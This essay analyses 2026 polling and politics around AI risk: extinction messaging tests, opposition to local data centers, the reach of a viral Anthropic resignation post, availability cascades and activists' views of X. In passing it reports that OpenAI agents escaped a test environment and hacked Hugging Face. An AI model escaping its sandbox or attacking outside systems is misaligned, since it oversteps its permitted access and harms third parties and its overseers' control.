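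Fear of death is the least convincing of these explanations. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also involve mass death, and they did better. Focus groups also kept bringing up teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Lack of personal experience fits better, because most people have had a job and know a child. But it doesn't explain why messages about mental health also did poorly, though that was largely because of one badly received message.

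A simpler explanation is that many people don't believe AI will cause extinction, so warnings about it don't get them to act. Researchers could check this by looking separately at the tests' participants who already thought extinction likely. The Argument's poll gives reason to doubt that belief alone would be enough to get people to act.

However, in experiments with 10,800 American and British participants, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about AI's immediate harms. People evidently don't just shut such warnings out, contrary to the argument from fear of death. Both results can still be right, because Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, while the British trial measured willingness to act.

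Nuclear weapons seem to contradict the claim that the threat of extinction can't mobilize people. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, made the public care more about the subject. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and that many remembered the Second World War. If this is why the film had that effect, a serious AI accident could make messages about extinction much more effective than they have been in tests so far.

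### Local opposition to data centers

Large numbers of Americans have acted against data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI systems. Lichtenberg writes that tracking polls by Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup all found that opinion shifted in February and March 2026, from an even three-way split to majority opposition. In later polls by Gallup and the Economist/YouGov, at least 71% opposed a local data center, more than opposed a nuclear plant.

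Annenberg's survey from the same two months found only 49% opposed and 21% in favor. The gap between the two results is smaller than it looks, because 30% of Annenberg's respondents were neutral, and 70% of those who took a side were opposed. Annenberg's summer survey showed that opinion hardened afterwards.

Residents also got results. The research group Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. That summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict new construction.

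By Lundry's count, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centers in November, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. (Ballotpedia counted 40 wins out of 41.) The places that voted aren't a random sample of the country, because residents in many of them were already angry. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents gathered signatures to force a vote on four rezonings, and about 80% of voters overturned them even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed. But national polls show a similar level of opposition. In the CBS News exit poll, 76% opposed a data center in their community, including 62% of Republicans.

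It's less clear that candidates gained from the issue. Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken a hard line on data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). But Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. That may be because Republicans had also turned against data centers, which left Democrats less to campaign on. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters who opposed a local data center still voted for their own party.

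Protests about AI risk have been tiny by comparison. About 300 people came to PauseAI's protest in London in February 2026, its largest up to that point. That is roughly one for every 30,000 people in Greater London.

The contrast is real but not entirely fair. Someone already at the polls can vote against a data center in a few seconds, while a march takes most of a day. Residents can also win, because a town council can refuse a building permit. No council can stop a company from training an AI model, so a Londoner who fears extinction may stay home because marching seems pointless. A ballot question on a pause would be a better comparison. Without one, the low turnout in London shows that few people are committed enough to march, but not how many agree with the marchers.

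### Does opposition to data centers come from fear of AI?

Public concern about data centers seems to come mainly from electricity bills. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centers, 23% chose higher power bills, 15% harms from AI, 15% strain on the grid and 13% water use. Even if everyone who chose harms from AI had extinction in mind, which is unlikely, they would be about one voter in seven.

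Opposition to data centers also grows as they get closer to home. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers in the country as a whole, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. Fear of extinction can't explain that increase, because an AI system that escaped human control would be just as dangerous to New Jersey residents if it had been trained in Texas.

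The ballot measures followed a similar pattern. Restrictions won an average of 79% of the vote when voters decided on a specific project, but only 51% when the measure was a procedural rule that didn't mention data centers. The one defeat, in Harwood, North Dakota, was a procedural rule that would have required an independent review of large industrial projects. This should worry AI safety campaigners a little, because much of what they ask for is procedural.

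Still, AI plays some part in the opposition to data centers. In the webinar Mills covered, Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said that people's broader anxieties about AI affect how they see the buildings, though he also thought their complaints about power and water were reasonable. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called data centers "soulless" and said nobody really works in them. Some wondered whether the facilities would be used to spy on them. Concern about AI's effect on the environment has also grown, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026), so people may be starting to see AI and data centers as a single issue.

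Many voters also resent having no say. In TrueDot's survey, 23% of voters named data centers themselves as an influence on how they voted, but 28% named politicians' failure to listen. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard from voters who felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control. These voters mean that companies and governments have stopped listening to them, while AI researchers who warn about loss of control mean that machines might stop obeying people. Someone could easily hold both views, but evidence that voters feel ignored doesn't show that they fear losing control of AI.

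Opposition to local data centers grew between Annenberg's two surveys, but people did not become gloomier about AI itself, which also suggests that the two attitudes are fairly separate. A pollster could test the link directly by asking people whether they would accept a data center that was guaranteed not to raise their bills, then asking those who still said no about AI.

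## When alarm spreads on X, does it reach the public or only politicians?

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post on X that passed 150 million views in two days. Politicians in Washington and London responded almost at once. The public's response is harder to measure because pollsters asked very few questions in the same words before and after the post. The best comparison between such questions shows almost no change in public opinion.

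### The resignation post

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on the first and largest stage of training AI models. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their work might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself and of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* calls him a low-level employee who had been at Anthropic for four months.

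Coxon's post contained no new evidence. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that Coxon shared no documents, gave no examples of negligence and proposed no law. Coxon mainly urged other AI researchers to call for different conditions. But he gave up his Anthropic shares just before the company was due to go public, which is some evidence that he meant what he wrote.

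Colleagues still at Anthropic then backed Coxon on X. Evan Hubinger, who estimates a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade, agreed with him about what people in the industry believe and added that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Two of the company's safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate".

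Lichtenberg compares Coxon's post with two similar earlier warnings that reached far fewer people. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and the post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", which got about 1 million views in 48 hours. Coxon's post had about 25 times as many views as Leike's and 150 times as many as Sharma's, although Leike was much better known.

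Timing probably explains part of the difference. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Local opposition to data centers had also grown. Hubinger's endorsement helped too, since a warning from someone who has quit is easier to dismiss than one from a manager who still works at the company.

### Why 150 million views are not 150 million people

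X counts a view each time a logged-in user sees a post, so someone who sees it on a laptop and again on a phone adds two views. The author's own views count too. A post that people keep quoting and arguing about can appear in the same feed many times in a day.

About 18% of American adults ever use X, or roughly 47 million people. The post had 150 million views, more than three times that number, so many must have come from people in other countries or from repeat views. If the average viewer saw it three times and half of the viewers were American adults, it reached 25 million of them, or about one in ten. Both assumptions are invented, but the post would not have reached most of the country under any plausible ones.

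Journalists can easily miss the difference. Lichtenberg correctly reports more than 100 million views, but later in the same article describes them as "over 100 million accounts on X" and treats them as a sign of public opinion. *Behind the Curtain* claims that the 36 hours after the post showed how fast "politics and public opinion are moving". Its evidence from those 36 hours was the view count and a series of statements by politicians, and nobody could have polled the public properly in that time.

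The warning did spread beyond X. Coxon gave interviews to major news organizations on the day he resigned, and the singer Sheryl Crow told her Instagram followers to take him seriously. Forlini noticed that, for the first time, a warning about AI had come up in a group chat with reporters who don't cover technology. Most Americans who heard of Coxon may well have heard of him outside X. Finding out how many did would require a survey, and none of the major September polls appears to have included the question.

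### Did public opinion change?

The cleanest comparison comes from Quinnipiac, which has asked Americans three times whether AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives:

| Quinnipiac poll | More harm | More good | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 13% |

Pessimism rose by 11 points in the year before Coxon's post and hardly changed over the six months that included it. Quinnipiac University's March poll surveyed a probability sample of 1,397 adults and had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll was about as precise, the true change since March could be anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3, which rules out a large increase but not a small one.

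The earlier rise may have come mostly from worries about jobs. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%. The share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose by only five points, to 74%.

Quinnipiac's question is a limited test of Coxon's influence because it was about daily life, while Coxon warned about extinction. A person could read the post, become frightened of superintelligence and still expect AI to mostly help with emails for the next few years. To measure the post's effect on fear of extinction, a pollster would have needed to ask about extinction shortly before September 8 and again afterwards.

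YouGov has repeated a question about extinction, but after a much longer gap. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would cause the end of humanity. In September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. The 19-point rise among liberals could have happened at any time in those three years.

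The lack of change among conservatives is more informative. News of the resignation presumably reached them too, and Ted Cruz, a leading Republican senator, took it seriously. If the news had made Americans in general more afraid of extinction, conservatives should have become more worried too, unless an earlier fall in worry had canceled out the rise. President Trump, who has dismissed warnings about extinction, may have influenced them more than anyone on X did.

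Some of YouGov's other results suggest that worry has increased recently. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a survey for The Economist on September 18–21, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. YouGov's British survey, *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, came after the same week of warnings.

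These results can be reconciled with Quinnipiac's. People may have started to take AI's risks more seriously without expecting more harm in their own lives. Sampling may also explain the difference, because YouGov uses an opt-in panel while Quinnipiac calls people at random. If YouGov's panel members spend more time online than most people, they were more likely to have seen the warnings.

The other well-known trends, including the Gallup and Pew ones described earlier, had their latest readings before the resignation. They show only that the mood was already getting worse, and not always by much. Two more surveys fit that pattern:

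- **Reuters/Ipsos:** In June 2026, 73% of Americans were worried about the increased use of AI, up from 68% in an earlier poll, according to The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026).
- **Rutgers University:** The share who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).

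Comparing one pollster's figure from before September with another's from after it is unreliable, because the apparent change depends on which polls are chosen. In May 2026, 71% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI was developing too fast, and in late September, 64% told AP-NORC the same thing. Those two figures would suggest that Coxon's warning reassured people. Comparing AP-NORC's figure with Pew's 63% from February would instead suggest that opinion had barely changed.

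Coverage of the most alarming figures from that month also gives no earlier result for the same question. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico on September 13–15. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) presents the total of 63% as new, which it may be. The Argument's poll from May and June, in which 27% thought extinction likely, can't be used as the earlier result, because someone who sees a "moderate" risk may not think extinction is likely.

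### What a before-and-after comparison can't show

Even if Quinnipiac had found a ten-point jump, it wouldn't have been clear that Coxon caused it, because so much else happened in the same few months. The Hugging Face hack and the open letter from AI company staff had both made news during the summer. In the week of the resignation, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki published his own concerns about the future of humanity. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, joined OpenAI's board and warned that people could permanently lose control of superintelligence, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

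Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling on the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing down. The New York Times covered it on September 12, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed it. Public First began interviewing people the next day. Respondents who saw a high risk might have been thinking of Coxon, of Amodei, Musk and Altman, or of an unrelated hack.

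A flat result is ambiguous too. Worry might have jumped on September 9 and faded before Quinnipiac's interviewers called, or it might have fallen over the summer and returned to its old level because of the warnings. Polls six months apart would show no change in either case.

Pollsters can get better evidence when a survey happens to be under way as news breaks, because they can compare people who answered just before the event with people who answered just after it, leaving little time for anything else to affect the answers. In its summer survey, Annenberg interviewed 652 people in late June and 668 in July, with a margin of error of about 5 points for each group (Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026)). If two groups of that size had been interviewed just before and just after September 8, only a difference of about 7 points or more would have been distinguishable from chance.

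Interviewing the same people again would be more likely to detect a change. Annenberg had already interviewed most of its panel twice, so a third round could show how many members had changed their minds since July. An experiment would be the best way to isolate the post's effect on people who read it. Researchers could show the post to a random half of a sample and something unrelated to the rest, then ask everyone how likely they thought extinction was. The experiment would not measure how many people the post reached.

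### How politicians responded

Politicians reacted within a day. By the afternoon of September 9, Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, had said the AI companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first". Representative Ted Lieu of California called again for a way to shut down dangerous AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing for senators the following week. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of Parliament proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

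Cruz's reaction was the most surprising. Axios describes the Texas senator as one of Washington's loudest advocates for beating China in AI, yet he called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed.

It's less obvious that the post changed anything for most of the others. Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence and a moratorium on data centers, and Lieu was reviving an existing idea. They may have used the attention to promote policies they had wanted for months. Axios writes that "countless" members of Congress called for new regulation but names five, fewer than 1% of its members.

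The calls continued after the first two days. On September 16, the day Politico published its poll, Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were rules, including mandatory safeguards and testing (Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026)). Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were also promoting their bill for a halt, which Data for Progress tested in its September poll.

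By early December there was no halt, ban or treaty, and the leading companies were still developing and releasing more powerful models. Legislation had not come as quickly as the first statements. This isn't strong evidence that the alarm had no effect, because Congress rarely passes a major law in three months, especially around an election.

### Why politicians may react when voters don't

Journalists are one link between X and politicians. McGregor's 2019 study, described earlier, found that reporters used posts to show what the public thought of candidates. In *Twitter's influence on news judgment* (2020), Shannon McGregor and Logan Molyneux showed 212 working American journalists either tweets or what looked like Associated Press headlines, and asked how newsworthy they were. Journalists who seldom used Twitter for work rated the tweets lower than the headlines. Those who used it routinely,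 and those with less experience, rated the two as equally newsworthy.

Almost any editor would consider a post with 150 million views newsworthy, so the Coxon case doesn't depend on this effect. The effect may matter more for the hundreds of smaller arguments about AI that reporters see on X every week. Politicians who read the resulting stories could think the whole country is discussing something that only people on X are discussing.

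Politicians also misjudge what their voters want. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed 3,765 state legislative candidates and sitting legislators in 2012 and 2014, asking them to estimate opinion in their districts on nine issues. Politicians in both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than estimates from large opinion polls indicated, often by more than ten percentage points, and Republicans were furthest off. One probable reason is that Republican voters were more likely to contact legislators, especially Republican ones.

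Staff don't necessarily correct the mistake. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes asked 101 senior congressional aides what their constituents thought about five policies, including background checks for gun buyers. The aides systematically misjudged their constituents' views, and those who relied more on conservative and business groups for information misjudged them more. Aides also tended to assume that constituents agreed with them. Only about a tenth of the aides contacted took part, so the sample may not be typical of Congress.

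These studies suggest that politicians misjudge public opinion because they infer it from the people they hear from. A senator whose staff spend a lot of time on X might overestimate how much voters care about extinction from AI, while one who hears mainly from AI companies' lobbyists might not know that 86% of Americans support independent safety standards.

Pablo Barberá and colleagues come closest to studying whether attention spreads from Twitter to Congress, in *Who Leads? Who Follows?* (2019). They sorted tweets from 2013 and 2014 by members of Congress and several groups of citizens into 100 topics, then tested whether daily changes in one group's attention to a topic predicted later changes in another's. Legislators were more likely to follow the public's attention than to lead it, even after the researchers accounted for news coverage. But they followed their own party's supporters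 more closely than they followed the general public.

"The public" in that study means Twitter users, so the results suggest that a topic can spread from users to legislators without most voters taking part, which fits September 2026 well. The results also concern what legislators talk about, not what they think or how they vote. If X affects politicians' attention more than their decisions, one would expect roughly a burst of statements followed by no new law. The data are old, though, and the site's users have changed a good deal since 2014.

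Another explanation is that politicians already knew voters wanted stricter rules. Coxon resigned eight weeks before the midterms. Later that month, 71% of respondents said they preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails (Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026)). Opinion had moved against AI by March, so politicians who spoke up in September may have been catching up with voters.

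The second is that they believed the warning. Cruz talked about the danger, not about what Texans thought of it. A legislator who hears that the head of alignment science at a leading AI company puts the chance of extinction above 10% has learned something important about AI experts, whatever the public thinks. X was a reasonable place to learn this, because Hubinger's post was direct evidence of his opinion. But the number of people who saw the post isn't evidence of what everyone else thinks.

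The politicians' statements alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Interviews with their staff might be, if researchers asked what people in the office had read that week and what they believed about voters before and after reading it.

### Was this an availability cascade?

Lichtenberg suggests that the reaction to Coxon may have been an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more and more plausible because people keep hearing it. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described this process in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). The name comes from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. If everyone is talking about killer AI, examples come easily, so people take the danger more seriously and talk about it even more.

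A cascade continues for two reasons. People who know little about a subject treat other people's apparent beliefs as evidence, and some who have doubts keep quiet because they don't want to look foolish or callous.

A large consensus can contain little information. Suppose people announce one after another whether they think a claim is true, and each has a private hunch that is right 60% of the time. The first two say it's true. The third has a hunch that it's false, but sensibly decides that two hunches outweigh one and says it's true as well. So does the fourth, who knows that the third would have said "true" either way, and so does everyone after that. Even if a thousand people end up agreeing, their agreement reflects only the first two hunches. If the claim is false, there is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that the first two people will both be wrong and everyone after them will repeat the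 mistake.

A cascade can spread a correct warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the reaction to Coxon isn't evidence for or against the danger.

Kuran and Sunstein were mainly worried about what happens when governments respond to public alarm, which can lead to laws that outlast it. One of their cases was Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built beside an old chemical dump. They argued that public alarm there in the late 1970s went well beyond the evidence of harm to residents' health and helped bring about the Superfund law of 1980, which paid for cleaning up toxic waste across the country.

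Some of what happened in September 2026 fits the theory. Coxon offered no new evidence, but his post got about 150 times as many views as a similar warning seven months earlier. Most people who shared it had no way to judge whether superintelligence was near. Early luck could explain part of the difference, since X's ranking system is more likely to show people a post that many others have already shared.

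Copying the crowd explains the endorsements less well, because Hubinger, Marks and Benton work on AI safety and had formed their views long before. Their agreement is still weaker evidence than three independent opinions, since they work for the same company and have presumably discussed the subject many times.

Doubters also showed little sign of feeling they had to keep quiet. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and the US president dismissed the whole idea. In Public First's poll, 26% of Americans said AI leaders who warn of extinction are trying to make their products look more powerful or important, while about half thought the leaders believed their own warnings.

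Within the AI industry, the pressure may previously have been to hide alarm. Sun's interviews, described earlier, suggest that some people there kept quiet about their fears to avoid being called doomers. If Coxon and Hubinger made it easier to speak, X would have filled with posts from people who had been alarmed for years, and from outside this would have looked the same as a cascade of new believers. Kuran's *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) explains how opinions that people have long hidden can come out all at once.

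The theory's central prediction, that people who keep hearing a claim come to believe it, has the weakest evidence. Expectations of harm in daily life stayed flat, and conservatives were no more worried about extinction than in 2023. Liberals became more worried, which could be a cascade within one political group, but could equally be a response to three years of rapid progress in AI or to a president they distrust. Attention did spread quickly among X users, journalists and politicians.

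Public First could test the theory further by asking its question again once AI extinction risk drops out of the news. If people feared extinction only because they kept hearing about it, the share who see at least a moderate risk should fall below the 63% recorded in mid-September.

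## Why do activists distrust X as a guide to the public?

In early 2024, Michaël Trazzi and Holly Elmore disagreed about whether X had replaced street protests. They were speaking in a live audio session on X, and The Inside View later published the conversation. Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, was planning a protest outside OpenAI's office after the company took on a military client. She hoped that protests would make working there less prestigious. She said OpenAI's staff had huge salaries and interesting work, and that everybody thought they were heroes.

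Trazzi doubted that a protest could change this. Gandhi's marches let everyone see how much support his cause had, he said, but people now look to X for that. He gave the example of the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. If millions of users are sending hearts to your boss, he argued, you feel that you're winning, and a few hundred people protesting outside the office won't change that, especially if everyone on X is making fun of them.

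Elmore replied that her campaign was mostly for ordinary people, older people and Republicans, who she said were the ones in favor of a pause. She conceded that OpenAI's staff wouldn't feel as much pressure from her older volunteers. She would have liked the AI safety community to apply that pressure, but many of its leaders now worked for AI companies.

Trazzi and Elmore can both be right, because he was talking about whose approval matters to AI company staff and she was talking about who might support a pause. X could be an excellent guide to opinion inside OpenAI even if it is a poor guide to public opinion.

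Elmore's picture of the public doesn't fit recent polls very well. In AP-NORC's September 2026 survey, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to say AI was developing too quickly, and people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. Her impression may have come from the people who volunteered.

### What X showed when OpenAI removed Sam Altman

OpenAI employees and well-known people in Silicon Valley backed Altman on social media even if they didn't know the board's exact reasons for firing him, according to Quartz's *Can OpenAI still lead without Sam Altman?* Hundreds of employees posted the same sentence on X, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and Altman replied with hearts. *OpenAI uprising offers a critical lesson on maintaining employee confidence in leadership* (Abrams and Williams, 2023) compares the employees' posts to the "I'm Spartacus" scene.

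In this case X was a good guide to what the staff would do. Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) reports that at least 725 of about 770 employees, or 94%, signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board reinstated Altman. But employees could have signed without approving of Altman. Elmore was disappointed that OpenAI's safety researchers signed, but some people explained to her that it might have made sense, because if everyone else was about to leave for Microsoft, Microsoft would need a safety team too.

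The public's view of the affair is less clear. *New Poll*, from the AI Policy Institute, reports a survey of 1,238 registered voters on November 29 and 30, 2023. In it, 59% said the leadership chaos at OpenAI increased the need for government regulation of AI, and 13% said it reduced it. But someone could think the board treated Altman unfairly and still want more regulation, so this result doesn't contradict the hearts on X.

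A later poll better shows how closely the crowd on X resembled the country. Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) found in April 2026 that 31% of adults weren't familiar with Altman and another 24% had no view either way, while 28% viewed him unfavorably and 18% favorably. Opinion may have soured since 2023, but it's unlikely that more people knew who he was then. Most Americans probably had no opinion of Altman when people on X were cheering for him.

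### Too many technologists?

Trazzi and Elmore agreed that people in technology are more likely to be on X than the average person. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, complained in *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* (2025) that AI safety campaigners had spent years persuading researchers, policymakers and "terminally online" X users while neglecting the general public, which is far larger and matters more politically.

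This is right about who is on X, since most Americans never use it. But having too many technologists skews opinion on X only on questions where technologists disagree with everyone else. They barely disagree about extinction. In YouGov's survey, 43% of technologists and 41% of all citizens were concerned about it. If half of the people posting about AI were technologists and the other half resembled the public, 42% of posters would be concerned.

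AI experts would distort the picture of public opinion much more. In Pew's survey, 56% of them expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 17% of the public. If experts made up half of the posters and the rest matched the public, about 37% of posters would be optimistic, more than double the public's share. The activists' complaint is therefore much stronger for AI experts than for technologists in general, and stronger for hopes about AI than for fear of extinction.

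### Jobs, friends and shares

Elmore mainly objects that many of the people who dominate the argument about AI have a stake in it. In the summer of 2026 she told Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, that people with shares in OpenAI and Anthropic "are kind of hoping that they win". She had already broken with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and supplied much of the early AI safety community. In her farewell post, *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, she describes people on the industry's "money and glory payroll" and promises to focus on the "moral majority" instead.

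The ties are real, but it's hard to use them to predict what a person will post. Liron Shapira, who interviewed Elmore, invests in AI stocks such as Google and praises Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. He also belongs to PauseAI US and hosts the show *Doom Debates*. Elmore told him that the investments were "playing with fire". In September 2026, some of the most alarming posts on X came from people who worked at Anthropic or had just left.

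Elmore's better argument is that ties to AI companies affect what people are willing to do about the danger. Her example was Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who published a long essay on the reasons against joining Anthropic and then joined. She called him a sellout on X. She argues that people can talk constantly about catastrophe without ever saying that the companies should stop, because their friends work there.

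Several readers of her farewell post objected. One had given $30,000 to PauseAI, partly because of her earlier writing, and thought it was a mistake to write such people off. Another cited a survey of users of the Effective Altruism Forum, where she had posted it:

| What users of the forum wanted | Share |
|---|---|
| Never build artificial general intelligence | 13% |
| Pause AI now in some form | 26% |
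| Pause if a particular event or threshold is reached | 21% |
| Some other regulation | 31% |
| Neutral | 5% |
| Accelerate AI in a safe US lab | 5% |

By this count, 60% wanted to stop AI development now, later or forever. A third reader answered that Elmore was accusing them of staying friendly with companies they believed might kill everyone, not of wanting to go faster.

Someone who jokes with Anthropic's staff on X might still tell a pollster that AI should be paused. An outsider who saw only the posts could easily mistake the friendliness for contentment with the pace of AI development.

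### Shoggoths

Ruthenis also complained about language, and the post's examples of what not to do included an X account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, which kept calling AI models "shoggoths" without explanation. Shoggoths are shapeless monsters from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, and on X the word suggests that something alien lies behind a chatbot's friendly manner. Ruthenis thought the account was building an echo chamber of frightened fanatics. Other heavy users had already decided that AI was really about China, free speech or some other issue they were already fighting over.

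Ruthenis offered no data for this, and has the same problem. The same post refers to "a lightcone-eating monstrosity", which roughly means an AI that consumes everything it could ever reach.

Still, the argument is plausible. People who don't know the vocabulary will find it hard to join the conversation, so those who do join will already have read a good deal about AI. There is also some evidence that the ideas reach more people in plain words. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservatives and liberals turned dials to show their reactions to messages about AI risk. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a case for safety guardrails that worked with men and women in both groups. The case began with familiar problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI model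 that escaped its test environment, and came to future catastrophes last.

Focus groups are small, and these included only conservatives and liberals, not people in the middle. They also tested how people react to a carefully arranged argument. The results suggest that people can be uninterested in shoggoths and still care about AI risk, but they don't show how many would take an interest in the subject unprompted.

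The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that informs the public about such dangers, thought Ruthenis was too negative. The founder replied that this is no longer a bubble, because some of Eliezer Yudkowsky's posts on X and some podcast interviews about extinction have millions of views. The founder also pointed out that journalists are on X. The point about journalists is stronger than the one about views, because millions of views can come from far fewer people, as with Coxon's post, and people who read an argument don't necessarily share its author's opinion.

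### "People bounce off it"

Activists also distrust X because they think the insiders who post there have misjudged the public before. When Elmore first became convinced of the danger, she asked people in AI safety why they didn't talk to the public about it. According to her, they said the idea was so weird that people "bounce off it", that looking weird was bad for the community, and that it was better to solve the problem themselves.

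Then ChatGPT came out, an open letter called for a six-month pause, and pollsters surveyed the public. *New survey* summarizes a YouGov poll of 20,810 American adults from the spring of 2023, in which 46% were concerned about extinction and 69% supported a six-month pause. The other polls from that spring found less support for a pause. Elmore saw a huge opening, but she says the people around her showed no enthusiasm for using it.

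She was right that the public didn't find worry about AI absurd, but the polls were less one-sided than she suggests. A round-up by AI Impacts that year included a Public First poll in which 39% wanted AI development to continue at about the same pace, 33% wanted to slow it and 11% wanted to accelerate it. An Ipsos poll in the same round-up offered only two answers, and 75% thought unchecked development was a bigger risk than regulation that slows AI down.

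The polls also didn't show whether people lose interest in the argument soon after hearing it, because telling a pollster that you support a pause takes only a few seconds. In The Argument's 2026 poll, hardly any of the voters who thought extinction likely ranked AI among their top two issues, which suggests that many people do lose interest. The insiders seem to have been wrong that the public would reject the idea, but partly right that it wouldn't hold their attention.

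Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a different worry in the AI safety community, that taking up ordinary concerns, such as job loss, would push extinction off the agenda. People who thought this way may have understood public opinion well and still preferred to talk about extinction.

### What volunteers hear on the street

People who talk to strangers about AI often find it encouraging. PauseAI volunteers who hand out leaflets say passers-by take little interest until they hear the subject is AI. Some are suspicious at first because they assume the volunteer is promoting it. By one organizer's estimate, between a quarter and a half are open to the idea that AI could cause human extinction, and most of the others don't argue but are more concerned about unemployment or deepfakes.

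One interviewer spent part of the summer of 2026 traveling from Chicago to Berkeley, mostly by bicycle, and asking people about AI along the way. *Recap of bike trip street interviews across America* reports that almost nobody knew what the newest systems could do. Almost everyone was worried about AI or became worried after thinking about it briefly. Many said it sounded possible that AI would go rogue and kill everyone, but this didn't seem to upset them much. They reacted far more strongly to a future in which machines did all the work and people were well looked after but no longer needed.

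The interviewer also noticed that one argument was common on X and extremely rare on the road. It was roughly that AI might kill us or leave us under the control of a few rich people, but nobody can predict the future, and AI might help me live longer. If the interviewer is right, X makes an unusual attitude look normal. The observation also fits the polls, in which few Americans want AI to develop faster.

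But the same recap shows how much an interviewer can influence the answers. People often brought up the water that data centers use. When the interviewer told them it wasn't a big problem, most agreed and moved on. The interviewer concluded that they had never really cared about water. That may be right, but people who drop a worry on a friendly stranger's word may also adopt one that way. The interviewer also reports that people became frightened after being walked through the steps towards superintelligence.

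Election canvassers have also noticed a change. *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk* describes canvassing in the spring of 2026 for candidates who favor AI safety, and dates the new openness to the previous six months. This timing roughly matches the rise in pessimism in Quinnipiac's surveys up to March 2026, but not the flat trend in Pew's. Voters may have become more willing to talk about a worry they already had.

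### The same test for the activists

The people who stop at a campaign stall are also a biased sample. In its guide to running a stall, PauseAI presents stalls as a way to recruit members and recommends a busy location and a sign such as "AI could lead to human extinction. Change my mind." That sign will mostly attract people who agree with it or enjoy an argument.

Suppose 1,000 people pass the stall and 300 of them are already worried about extinction. If 6% of the worried people stop and 2% of the others do, the volunteers will talk to 18 worried people and 14 others. They will conclude that most of the town is worried, when the true figure is 30%.

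Politeness also widens the gap between the reactions activists get on X and on the street. Someone who thinks that fear of extinction is nonsense can post a rude reply on X in ten seconds, but on the street they will probably take the leaflet, say thanks and keep walking. A volunteer could therefore meet hostility on X and warmth on the street even if the same people were in both places.

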